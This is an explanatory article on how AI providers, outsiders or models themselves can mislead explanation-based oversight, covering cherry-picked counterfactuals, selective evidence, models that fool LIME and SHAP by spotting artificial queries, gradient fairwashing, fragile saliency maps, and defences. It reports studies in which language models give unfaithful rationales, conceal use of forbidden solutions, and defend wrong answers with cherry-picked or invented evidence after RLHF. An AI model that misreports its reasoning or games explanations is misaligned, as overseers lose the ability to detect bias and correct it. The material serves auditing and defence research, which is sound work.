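# Adversarially chosen explanations and their danger to explanation-based oversight

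## How explanations are used to oversee AI systems

An explanation of an AI system's output describes how and why the system produced it. Auditors, regulators, developers and customers often judge a system mainly from such explanations because they cannot inspect all of it. This practice is called explanation-based oversight. The overseer reads the explanation and judges the system from it, and the provider produces or selects the explanation. Their interests can conflict, and a provider who wants a particular verdict can often steer the overseer towards it without stating anything false.

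*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual example of a refused loan. In this hypothetical case, a lender named Bob uses a model that assesses applicants by their income, gender and years of work. The model rejects Alice, and she asks Bob for an explanation under European data protection law. Bob knows that the model would have accepted Alice if she were a man, but he would rather she didn't find out.

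### Four explanations of one refusal

Bob could answer with a feature attribution, which gives each input a score that is supposed to measure its contribution to the output. In the most common kind, the scores add up to the output. Alice's attribution might show a large score against her for income, a smaller one for years of work, and almost nothing for gender.

In the story, Bob gives Alice a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. He writes that the model would have accepted her if she had earned 10,000 euros more and worked two more years. Alice finds this reasonable. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and receives the loan.

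If Bob used a language model, it could also write a rationale, such as a paragraph that compares Alice's debts with her income and concludes that the risk is too high. Language models often write out such reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. If an auditor investigated complaints like Alice's, Bob could provide excerpts from his records, for example the files of five men with the same income as Alice whom the model also rejected.

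Attributions and counterfactuals are usually post hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes after the decision, for a model that people cannot understand just by reading it. They are also usually local. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) points out that no general method exists for summarising everything a complex model does, so each explanation covers one decision about one person and does not show how the model would treat the next applicant.

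### Why overseers depend on explanations

An auditor with access to a three-input model could vary the inputs and see how the output changes. But real decision systems often use dozens or hundreds of facts about a person, and language models are far harder to understand. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the company's researchers needed a few hours to understand the internal circuits they had traced for a prompt of only tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the computation. A loan file can easily be longer than that prompt, and a large lender has thousands of files. Post hoc explanations also suit companies because, as Bordt and colleagues note, they don't limit the model's complexity or require anyone to disclose the model.

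Different overseers want different things from an explanation. Alice wants to know whether the refusal was discriminatory and what she could do about it. A developer looks for shortcuts, such as a medical model that reaches its diagnosis through a spurious correlation, and safety researchers look for deception. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated how often researchers rely on chain of thought for such purposes. They collected 1,000 papers on the technique from 2024 and 2025 and had a language model grade excerpts from each. In 18.6% of the papers, the method depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation, and a further 3.1% relied on it for safety or to argue that a system was fit to deploy. Among the 35 medical papers, the combined share was 40%. These figures are rough because the grading was automatic,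 but they indicate that the practice is common.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a model's output is faithful if it matches what produced the output, and plausible if readers find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case because people act on it. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation describes the model's real reasoning.

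Alice's attribution, with its near-zero score for gender, looks right because lenders do care about income, but it is wrong. A faithful explanation can also look wrong. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found that two of Google's Gemma models approved loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often when the wording was formal. A letter telling an applicant that she was refused a loan because her writing was informal could be faithful, but she would probably think it was a mistake.

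Bob's counterfactual is harder to classify because it is true that more income and two more years of work would have changed the decision. Barez and colleagues propose four conditions for faithful written reasoning. A stated reason should be causally relevant, so that replacing it with its opposite could change the conclusion. The conclusion should depend on the stated reasons and not on some factor behind them. The account should be complete, disclosing every critical cause but not necessarily every computation. It should also be sound by ordinary standards of reasoning, though they apply this condition less strictly, since a model may reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. Bob's counterfactual does well on relevance but fails on completeness, and Alice cannot tell from the counterfactual alone that it is incomplete.

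The loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues shows the same gap in rationales that real models wrote. From 2,500 synthetic applications, they produced pairs that differed in one attribute and gave them to seven language models. When a model's decision changed within a pair, they checked whether its written reasoning cited the attribute as a reason. In one pair, which differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. Neither rationale cited religion. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which the model treated as an insurmountable concern when it rejected the application and as a minor one, outweighed by creditworthiness, when it approved it.

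A single flipped decision could be chance, so the totals matter more. Over all 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Five of the seven models favoured women by about two points, the reverse of Alice's situation, again mostly without mentioning gender in their explanations. Some of the paired applications may have differed in more than the intended attribute, because a language model wrote the variations. The effects are also small, though a lender that automates its decisions would apply them to every applicant.

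Nobody could have found this by reading the rationales. The general reason, according to Jacovi and Goldberg, is that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure its plausibility. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would perform well, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system works.

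Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for example by deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the decision changes. These indirect tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg advised asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful outright.

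### What a provider is free to choose

Bob may be able to do up to three things: shape the model, choose among valid explanations of it, and choose which true evidence the auditor sees.

Shaping the model is the most technical of these. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers on manipulated explanations, including methods that adjust a model so that its explanations change while its predictions stay nearly the same. Hinns and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model discriminated on real data but still received innocent-looking attributions. Some attribution methods probe a model with artificial inputs, many of them unlike anything in the real data (off-distribution inputs), and the model could behave differently on those. Fairwashing means using explanations to make a model look fairer than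 it is.

Bob can mislead Alice without any of that. Many different changes to her application would have flipped the decision, and he could truthfully report any of them. He had said that he preferred explanations that change the fewest features. The explanation about gender changes one feature and the one he sent changes two, so by his own rule he should have sent the one about gender. He sent a cherry-picked explanation, which is a valid explanation that a provider reports even though another ranks higher under the provider's true selection rule. Alice cannot tell that it was cherry-picked because she does not see the alternatives.

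When the auditor arrives, Bob can choose which evidence to show. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) bases its experiments on a simple economic model of this situation. A sender holds N pieces of evidence and can show at most K of them to a receiver, who can verify whatever the sender shows. Suppose Bob holds the files of 50 men with the same income as Alice, and the auditor has time for five. Verification rules out fabrication, such as altering a file. Bob could still practise concealment, by handing over two files when he could show five, or selection, by handing over five genuine files, all of them refusals, and leaving out the 45 men whom the model accepted. The model refused those five men because they had all worked for less time than Alice.

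Checking that the files are genuine detects fabrication, and counting them detects concealment, but neither check detects selection. When K equals N, the sender has nothing to select from and can distort only by concealing. As N grows relative to K, the sender can select, and it no longer needs to conceal anything once it has enough favourable files to fill the allowance. Farina and colleagues attribute the limit K to how much a receiver can take in or how much anyone has the resources to verify. Overseers rely on explanations because of these same limits, so those who need explanations most tend to leave providers the most room to select.

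In practice, messages mix checkable facts with uncheckable claims. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, built a game in which one language model tries to persuade another with a limited verification budget. In their insurance example, the sender reports a real lab test, exaggerates the diagnosis and omits the patient's risk factors. The screening model checks part of the claim and treats the missing risk factors as a reason for caution, but still assesses the case too favourably. Mahmud and colleagues score omission, false statements about checkable facts, and exaggeration of uncheckable ones separately, and found that senders shift between them as verification gets easier or harder.

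### Kinds of provider

Bob is a company facing a customer or an auditor, a situation Bordt and colleagues call adversarial. He expects Alice to use the explanation against him, so he has an incentive to make the decision impossible to contest. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with cooperative settings, such as a firm that builds a skin cancer tool together with the doctors who will use it. There the provider and the reader both want the most informative explanation, and an attribution method that would be a poor safeguard for Alice can be useful for debugging.

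An outsider may also tamper with an explanation that an honest provider passes on. The best-known demonstrations use images. Baniecki and Biecek show a photograph of a dog altered too slightly for a person to notice. The model still classifies it as a dog, but the explanation changes drastically. Other attacks corrupt the data behind the model or the explanation. An outsider who attacked Bob's system in any of these ways would mislead both Bob and his auditor, so questioning Bob's motives would not help the auditor.

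The provider can also be the AI system itself. Developers commonly train language models on preferences. People, or a reward model that stands in for them, score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores are based only on the text. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) observes that if the scorer favours answers that look logical, a confident false explanation scores higher than an admission of uncertainty. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested this mechanism with algebra problems. Their prompt included worked solutions, sometimes for the same problem, and told the model not to use them. When a reward model picked the best of 16 answers, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of answers that admitted using the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Swapping in an irrelevant solution cut accuracy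 by 15 points, so the model was clearly using the solutions it was told to ignore. It depended on them no more than it had without the reward model's selection. When the researchers trained models on the reward model's preferences, this dependence grew in seven of eight comparisons, and admissions did not increase to match.

People also make mistakes when they score AI outputs. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models with RLHF and asked human evaluators to judge the results, allowing three minutes for an answer about a long text and ten for a computer program. Training barely improved correctness, but the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the text questions and 18.3 for the programs. In the text task, the trained model defended wrong answers with evidence it had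 cherry-picked or made up. Evaluators with more time might have caught more of this, though short deadlines are common in practice.

None of these developers set out to build a misleading model, and a model can give an unfaithful explanation without any motive. When Anthropic asked its model Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Its circuits showed two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic on its own. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues more broadly that the way developers train language models favours convincing explanations over accurate ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested a reasoning model and found cases where the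 chain of thought contained no false statements but left out an important part of the decision.

Looking for bad intent is a poor substitute for checking the explanation itself. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity and had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did no better than chance on their own models, which had become misleading by accident.

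## Why feature attributions can look faithful and still mislead

Bob could give Alice an attribution with a near-zero score for gender without falsifying any numbers. Common attribution methods use a model's outputs on artificial inputs or its slope at a single point, and a model can behave differently there than it does on real applicants. An auditor who ran standard software on Bob's actual model could get the same score.

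### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple model to a classifier's outputs near one input. LIME is designed to work with any classifier because it needs only those outputs.

Let $f$ be Bob's model and $x$ Alice's application. LIME makes many altered copies $z$ of $x$. In a table of numbers it usually adds random noise to each feature, in a text it deletes words, and in a photograph it greys out patches. It then runs $f$ on every copy and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original:

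$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. Finally, LIME searches for the linear model $g$ that best reproduces the answers of $f$ on the nearby copies, by minimising

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for using many features, which keeps the explanation short enough to read. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. If $g$ came out as 0.6 times income plus 0.3 times years of work, an overseer would conclude that income mattered most and gender not at all.

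Ribeiro and colleagues describe a case where feature attribution worked well. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training set. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer who saw this would stop trusting the classifier despite its accuracy.

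Nobody had built that classifier to look good under LIME, though. Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest measuring how closely $g$ fits $f$ and showing users the result, but they measure the fit on the same altered copies. If a model treats artificial inputs differently from real ones, $g$ can fit it very well on the copies and still be wrong about real applicants.

### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows from game theory, where Shapley values divide a group's winnings among its members according to what each contributed. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the members and the model's output as the winnings. Let $F$ be the set of all $M$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the output one would expect knowing only the features in the set $S$. The attribution of feature $i$ is

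$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The square bracket measures how far the expected output moves when one learns feature $i$ in addition to $S$. The fraction averages this over every order in which one could learn the features. With two features there are only two orders, so the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big]$$

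Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have three attractive properties together. The values add up to the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output. A missing feature gets a value of zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features, that feature's value does not fall.

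The proof takes $v$ as given, but $v$ is hard to compute. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the known features. Estimating that for Alice's income alone would require the records of many people with exactly her income, and every other combination of features would require its own matching records. Practical versions of SHAP therefore usually assume that the features are independent and fill in the unknown ones from other people's records. If Bob's data included ages, this procedure could easily produce a record of a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

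LIME's noise creates similar off-distribution inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, plotted the records of several thousand criminal defendants together with LIME's altered copies. Even after they reduced the data to two dimensions, the copies were visibly separate from the real records.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose that Bob's application form records gender ($x_1$, 1 for a man and 0 for a woman) and title ($x_2$, 1 for "Mr" and 0 for "Ms"). Half the applicants are men, and the two entries always agree. Bob can choose between the model $f = x_1$, which accepts everyone recorded as a man, and the model $f = x_2$, which accepts everyone titled "Mr". The models make the same decision about every real applicant, and both refuse every woman.

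Alice's record is (0, 0). For the model that reads gender, the expected output is 0.5 when one knows nothing and 0 when one knows her gender. If one knows only her title, SHAP fills in gender from other people's records and gets 0.5 again. The formula then gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0-0.5)+\tfrac{1}{2}(0-0.5) = -0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5-0.5)+\tfrac{1}{2}(0-0) = 0$$

For the model that uses the title, the two scores are reversed, and gender gets zero. LIME shows the same contrast because it changes the two entries separately, and only one of them affects the output. The difference comes entirely from women titled "Mr" and men titled "Ms", who do not exist in the data.

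Both attributions correctly identify the column that the model uses, which is useful for debugging. But the auditor wants to know whether the lender refuses women because they are women, and for that purpose an attribution of zero for gender is badly misleading.

One could instead compute $v$ as Lundberg and Lee define it, without assuming independence. Alice's title then reveals her gender, so knowing either entry brings the expected output to 0, and both models get a score of −0.25 for each feature. The attribution now depends only on how the model treats real people, so Bob gains nothing by switching columns. But it also gives half the credit to a column that the model never reads. Neither version can serve both the programmer and the auditor, and most of the proposed defences face the same conflict.

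### A term that is zero for every applicant

Neural networks allow a kind of attribution that takes less computation because it uses the model's gradient. The gradient gives a slope for each input feature, which is how fast the output would change if that feature changed slightly. Some methods use the slopes directly, some multiply each slope by the feature's value, and integrated gradients averages the slopes along a path from a neutral input to the real one. For photographs, the result is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the highest scores.

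*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a loan model that computes 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income. Its slopes are 0.9 and 0.1, so the discrimination is easy to see. If the form also asks for taxes paid, and everyone pays 40% of their income, then 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant. Adding 1,000 times this quantity to the model's score changes nobody's decision, but the slopes become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so gender looks irrelevant by comparison.

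In this simple case, an alert auditor could recover the original 0.1 × income by multiplying the scores for income and taxes by the applicant's values and adding the results, 400.1 × income and −400 × income. But the auditor would have to know which features to combine, and in data with hundreds of features, the relationships may be nonlinear and involve many features at once.

Anders and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose that the real data vary in only $d$ directions within a space of $D$ input numbers. Then for any classifier and any target explanation, there is another classifier that agrees with the original on all the data and has nearly the desired gradient. After suitable scaling, the mean squared error is at most $d/D$. This is possible because training determines the slopes only in the directions in which the data vary. The problem is serious for photographs, which contain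 many pixels but vary in comparatively few ways. The result is much less informative for a table of three unrelated columns, where $d$ and $D$ are equal.

The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can find such a classifier, so Anders and colleagues also ran experiments on three standard image collections. They altered networks to produce explanations shaped like the number 42. The resulting explanations had a similarity of about 0.8 to this target, where 1 means identical, while accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single altered network changed the explanations given by plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients.

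### Results on criminal justice and credit data

Slack and colleagues measured how far a dishonest provider could exploit LIME and SHAP. They used three public data sets: COMPAS (6,172 Florida defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending), Communities and Crime (1,994 American communities) and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants). For each, they wrote a rule that decided entirely on race or gender. They then built models that applied this rule when an input looked real and used a harmless decoy feature when it looked artificial.

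The sensitive feature ranked first in the attribution for the undisguised rule. The table gives the share of held-out cases in which it no longer ranked first once the rule was disguised. The last column gives the share of real cases in which the model built to fool SHAP still made the same decision as the discriminatory rule.

| Data set | LIME | SHAP | SHAP, two decoys | Decisions unchanged (SHAP) |
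|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (race) | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime (race) | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit (gender) | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

LIME's rankings were wrong more often than SHAP's. In one COMPAS case, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to zero, and the full amount shifted to the decoy. Slack and colleagues attribute SHAP's better results with two decoys to the requirement that its scores add up, which spreads the credit over several features when no single one stands out. The models built to fool LIME also matched the discriminatory rule on every held-out case, so the provider could hide the rule without changing any of those decisions. Hiding it from SHAP did change decisions, and on the crime data a quarter of the real cases got a different answer from the one the rule would have given.

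The deception depends on the model's ability to tell artificial inputs from real ones. Slack and colleagues measured this ability with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. LIME resisted the deception until the score reached about 0.8, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but gradually. The exact settings of each method made little difference, but the choice of method mattered, because models built to defeat LIME did not work against SHAP. An auditor therefore gains some protection by not announcing which method she will use.

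These were extreme models, since few lenders would decide on gender alone, and the results don't show how well the same trick would hide a smaller bias mixed in with legitimate factors. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results. LIME failed sharply above an F1 score of 0.75, while SHAP worsened gradually from about 0.5. The replication relied mostly on the original code, so it confirms the calculations but doesn't show that the effect extends to other models or data.

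Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, adjusted ordinary neural networks so that the slope of the output with respect to a sensitive feature was close to zero for the people in the training data. Their method did not involve telling real inputs from artificial ones. A flat slope is weak evidence that a model ignores a feature when that feature takes only two values, because the output can be level around "man" and around "woman" and still jump in between.

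The tests covered ten sensitive features (age, gender, race and marital status, in various combinations), four data sets and six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. On a census data set with gender as the sensitive feature, SHAP ranked gender among the five most important features for about 3,800 people before the adjustment, and LIME did so for about 4,000. After the adjustment, the number fell to practically zero for SHAP and 29 for LIME. The effect also held for people who were not in the networks' training data.

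Dimanov and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, and it was 2 to 6 percentage points on unseen data. But the adjustment also changed 7% to 19% of individual decisions, so it altered the networks' behavior as well as their explanations. By standard measures of fairness, such as whether deserving men and women had the same chance of a good outcome, some networks became less fair, some became fairer, and others barely changed. The attribution for the sensitive feature nearly vanished in all of them, so an auditor could not have used it to determine which networks had become more or less fair.

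Even an accurate attribution of zero to a sensitive feature is weak evidence that a model is fair. Dimanov and colleagues construct a small example in which the model's output does not depend on gender, yet every deserving man gets a good outcome and the only deserving woman does not, because she differs from the men in another feature.

### Why a tiny change to an image can move its explanation

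In all these studies the provider altered the model, but an outsider can tamper with the input image instead. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 images that a network had classified correctly and changed every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. After random noise alone, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 pixels ranked most important were still in the top 1,000, for all three attribution methods they tried. Deliberately chosen changes had a much larger effect. In one image of a truck, the highlighted region moved to a cloud above it, though the network still classified the image as a truck.

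Explanations based on training examples were fragile too. Ghorbani and colleagues tested a method that finds the training images with the most influence on a classification, using pictures of roses and sunflowers. After a small deliberate change to the picture being classified, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

They explain this with the second derivatives of the network's score $S$, which measure how quickly the slopes themselves change. For a small change $\delta$ to the input $x$,

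$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where the matrix $H$ (the Hessian) contains the second derivatives. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so the gradient is the same everywhere and nobody can move it by changing the input. In a curved model, the number of inputs makes a large difference. Take the simplest case, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, where $g$ is a curved function and the weights $w$ have length 1. Changing every input by $\varepsilon$ in a random direction typically shifts $w \cdot x$ by about $\varepsilon$, because most of the changes cancel. If they all push the same way, the shift can reach $\varepsilon$ times the square root of the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so a coordinated change can have almost 400 times the effect of a random one.

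In that simple model, the same change would also move the prediction. But in deeper networks, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that most disturbs the explanation can be at right angles to the one that most disturbs the prediction. A network with very stable predictions can therefore have unstable explanations.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, give a geometric account. All the images that a network scores equally as "dog" form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it, in the same way that the steepest path up a hill is at right angles to the contour line. A walker who follows a contour line stays at the same height. Where the line bends sharply, however, the uphill direction swings round within a few steps. For two images $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

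$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,p_0) \le \beta C\, d(p,p_0)$$

Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $d$ is the distance between the images along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature nearby. $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $\beta$ on how abruptly its units switch on. Many networks use units whose output is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. This creates kinks where the curvature is infinite, so the bound no longer limits anything.

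The researchers tested six attribution methods on 100 images each. They could make one photograph's explanation closely resemble another's, and in one case they made an explanation spell out a sentence saying it had been manipulated. The classification stayed the same in every example.

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the network is fragile, not the attribution method. The saliency map for each of the two images correctly shows the network's slopes at that image, and those slopes really are different. This is little help to a doctor who must decide where to take a biopsy. She reads the map as a statement about the tumour, so the maps for two scans that look identical to her should not point to different places.

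### Smoothing, and tests on newer models

The bound suggests making $\beta$ smaller as a remedy. Dombrowski and colleagues compute the explanation from a copy of the network with its kinks rounded off, while the original network continues to make the predictions. An older method, SmoothGrad, has a similar effect by adding random noise to the input several times and averaging the resulting gradients. Both methods largely restored the original explanations. They were also considerably harder, though not impossible, to manipulate when the attacker knew about the smoothing and targeted it directly. SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50 times the computation of a single gradient, while the rounded copy needs no extra computation. The remaining drawback is that the explanation describes a slightly different network from the one in use.

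Smoothing also doesn't correct the attributions for the loan model with the added tax term. That model's slopes are the same everywhere, so averaging them over nearby applicants gives the same misleading numbers. Smoothing protects an honest provider from outsiders, but it doesn't protect the auditor from a dishonest provider.

Most of these experiments are from 2017 to 2020 and used networks that are very small by current standards, but more recent work still finds the weakness. *eXIAA* (2025) disrupted image explanations with changes that people could not see and that had little effect on the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the early results as still valid and proposes a formal stability requirement that an attribution never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

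Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, tested three versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's heatmaps show which parts of an image best fit a given word. After imperceptible changes to the images, no predicted probability moved by more than 0.004, but the overlap between the old and new highlighted areas, where 1 would mean no change, fell to between 0.45 and 0.61 on two image collections. On a third, it stayed between 0.73 and 0.87. The largest version was not clearly safer than the smaller ones. Changes computed for one version also shifted the heatmaps of another to some extent, so keeping a model's internals private gives only partial protection.

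CLIP dates from 2021 and is much smaller than the models behind current chatbots. There is even less evidence on language models. Baniecki and Biecek's list of attacks includes only one on text, against two small models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. But the general argument also applies to language models, because LIME explains a text by deleting words from it, and sentences with random words missing are easy to tell from ordinary prose.

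### Keeping the queries close to real data

If artificial inputs cause the problem, making them more realistic should help. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) reviews several attempts. Neighborhood SHAP fills in missing features from people who resemble the applicant. CLIME, a variant of LIME, lets an expert rule out impossible combinations. Both weakened the deception that Slack and colleagues had demonstrated. Carmichael and Scheirer object that CLIME needs hand-written rules and works only with discrete data, and that nobody had established whether Neighborhood SHAP keeps the properties that made SHAP attractive. Baniecki and Biecek add another proposal, which replaces unknown features with "knockoffs", artificial values that preserve the statistical relationships in the data.

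For gradients, Anders and colleagues discard the part that points away from the real data. In the loan example, this gives about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, whether or not Bob has added the extra term, so gender ranks first again. Taxes get a little credit even though the original model doesn't use them, which is the same compromise as splitting the score between gender and title.

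The hardest step is finding out which directions the real data occupy. In the loan example, the auditor can work this out from the tax rate. For a collection of small colour photographs, Anders and colleagues had to train an additional network for about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they call the task challenging for larger images. Attacking the corrected explanations directly is harder, but Anders and colleagues do not claim that it is impossible. The auditor also needs a good sample of real data, and if Bob supplies it, he may be able to influence the result by choosing which records to include.

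### Detecting a model that treats queries differently

Carmichael and Scheirer look for signs of manipulation without changing LIME or SHAP. Their auditor has her own collection of real records, and she compares the model's answer to each query with its answers for the most similar real records. These answers should mostly agree if the model has not been manipulated. If its answers to the artificial queries differ from this comparison set much more than its answers to real ones do, the model may be switching between two sets of behaviour.

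On the same three data sets, this test flagged every deceptive model and no honest ones, provided that the auditor set the threshold correctly. That was easy for SHAP, where honest models scored between −0.05 and 0.00 and deceptive ones between 0.12 and 0.25. For LIME, the highest honest score was 0.11 and the lowest deceptive score was 0.12. LIME's noise is so unrealistic that even an honest model gives odd outputs on it. A real auditor has to choose a threshold before she knows which models are deceptive, and a margin of 0.01 on three data sets is too small to rely on.

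The same comparison can repair an explanation. The auditor discards the suspicious queries, generates new ones and recomputes the attribution. Carmichael and Scheirer measured the correlation between LIME's ranking and the features the model actually used. On COMPAS it was 0.31 for an honest model and 0.10 for a deceptive one with two decoys, and the repair restored it to 0.31. Most of the added work is the extra queries to the audited model. The experiments covered only the deception by Slack and colleagues, with models that decided by simple rules, so they don't show how the test would perform on a model like those of Dimanov and colleagues, which does not switch between behaviours.

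### Combining several methods

A provider who has prepared for one attribution method may be unprepared for another, so an auditor could run several and combine them. Baniecki and Biecek describe a defence that averages the attribution maps from different image methods. When an attacker had manipulated only one of the maps, the average stayed close to the original. The drawbacks are that the auditor has to run every method and that the average is harder to interpret than any single map.

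Chauhan and colleagues tried this on tabular data by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. On COMPAS, the combination kept identifying race in more than 80% of cases until the F1 score of the provider's detector reached about 0.75. Its identification rate then declined more slowly than that of LIME alone. They acknowledge that nobody had built a detector specifically against the combination, and that they had not checked how well it explains ordinary models. Multiplication also fails if a provider drives the LIME score for race to zero, as Slack and colleagues did, because the product is then zero whatever the SHAP score is.

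Combining attribution methods helps only when they fail independently. Dimanov and colleagues trained networks that hid the sensitive feature from six methods at once, and Anders and colleagues built a network that changed the explanations from three. When methods all depend on the same gradients, their agreement adds little evidence that an explanation is faithful.

Developers can also train the model so that its explanations are stable. Baniecki and Biecek describe training methods that penalise sharp curvature, which takes extra computation, and newer methods that certify that no manipulated explanation exists within a given range of inputs or model weights. These penalties are useful to a hospital that wants to protect its own system, but Bob has no reason to use them. Baniecki and Biecek also found several kinds of attack with no clear defence, including hidden triggers planted in a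 model, corrupted training data, and attacks specific to language.

Nearly all of these defences assume that the overseer computes the attribution, or at least can query the model freely. Alice can do neither, because she receives only what Bob sends. Baniecki and Biecek describe a study of this situation, in which a company answered customers with explanations of a harmless substitute model. A customer might eventually notice an inconsistency, but in the experiments this took an impractical number of requests.

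## Choosing a convenient explanation among many valid ones

Bob can also mislead Alice without tampering with his model, because most decisions have many valid explanations and he can send whichever one suits him.

### Why one decision has many explanations

If Bob's model awards points and accepts anyone who reaches 100, and Alice has 80, then any change worth at least 20 points is a valid counterfactual. A higher income might be enough, or more years of work, or a combination of the two. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of features. On the German Credit data, which has 20 features, Bordt and colleagues report more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant.

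In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) compare ten counterfactual algorithms on one unsuccessful applicant from an Australian credit data set. One algorithm found no counterfactual. Of the others, one changed only the applicant's other investments, one changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, and one changed all 14 features, including sex. By switching algorithms, a provider could get any feature into the explanation. They cite earlier work showing that providers can often keep a particular feature out as well.

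Attributions have the same problem, though it is harder to see. When features act in combination, there is no unique way to divide the output among them. Bordt and colleagues argue that there is generally no single true reason for a complicated model's decision, and that even an expert with full access to the model could not find one. The expert could establish many facts about the model, such as its slope at Alice's application or the distance from there to the nearest acceptance, but each explanation method reports only some of them. Bordt and colleagues compare this to clustering data, where two groupings can both be reasonable and neither is more correct. An overseer can still reject bad methods, such as one whose results barely depend on the model.

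Bob can still have something to hide even when there is no single true reason for the decision. His choice of explanation method doesn't change whether the model would have accepted Alice if she were a man, but it does affect whether she finds out.

### Four choices that shape an explanation

Bordt and colleagues list four things a provider can choose: the explanation method, its parameters, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, and the reference data.

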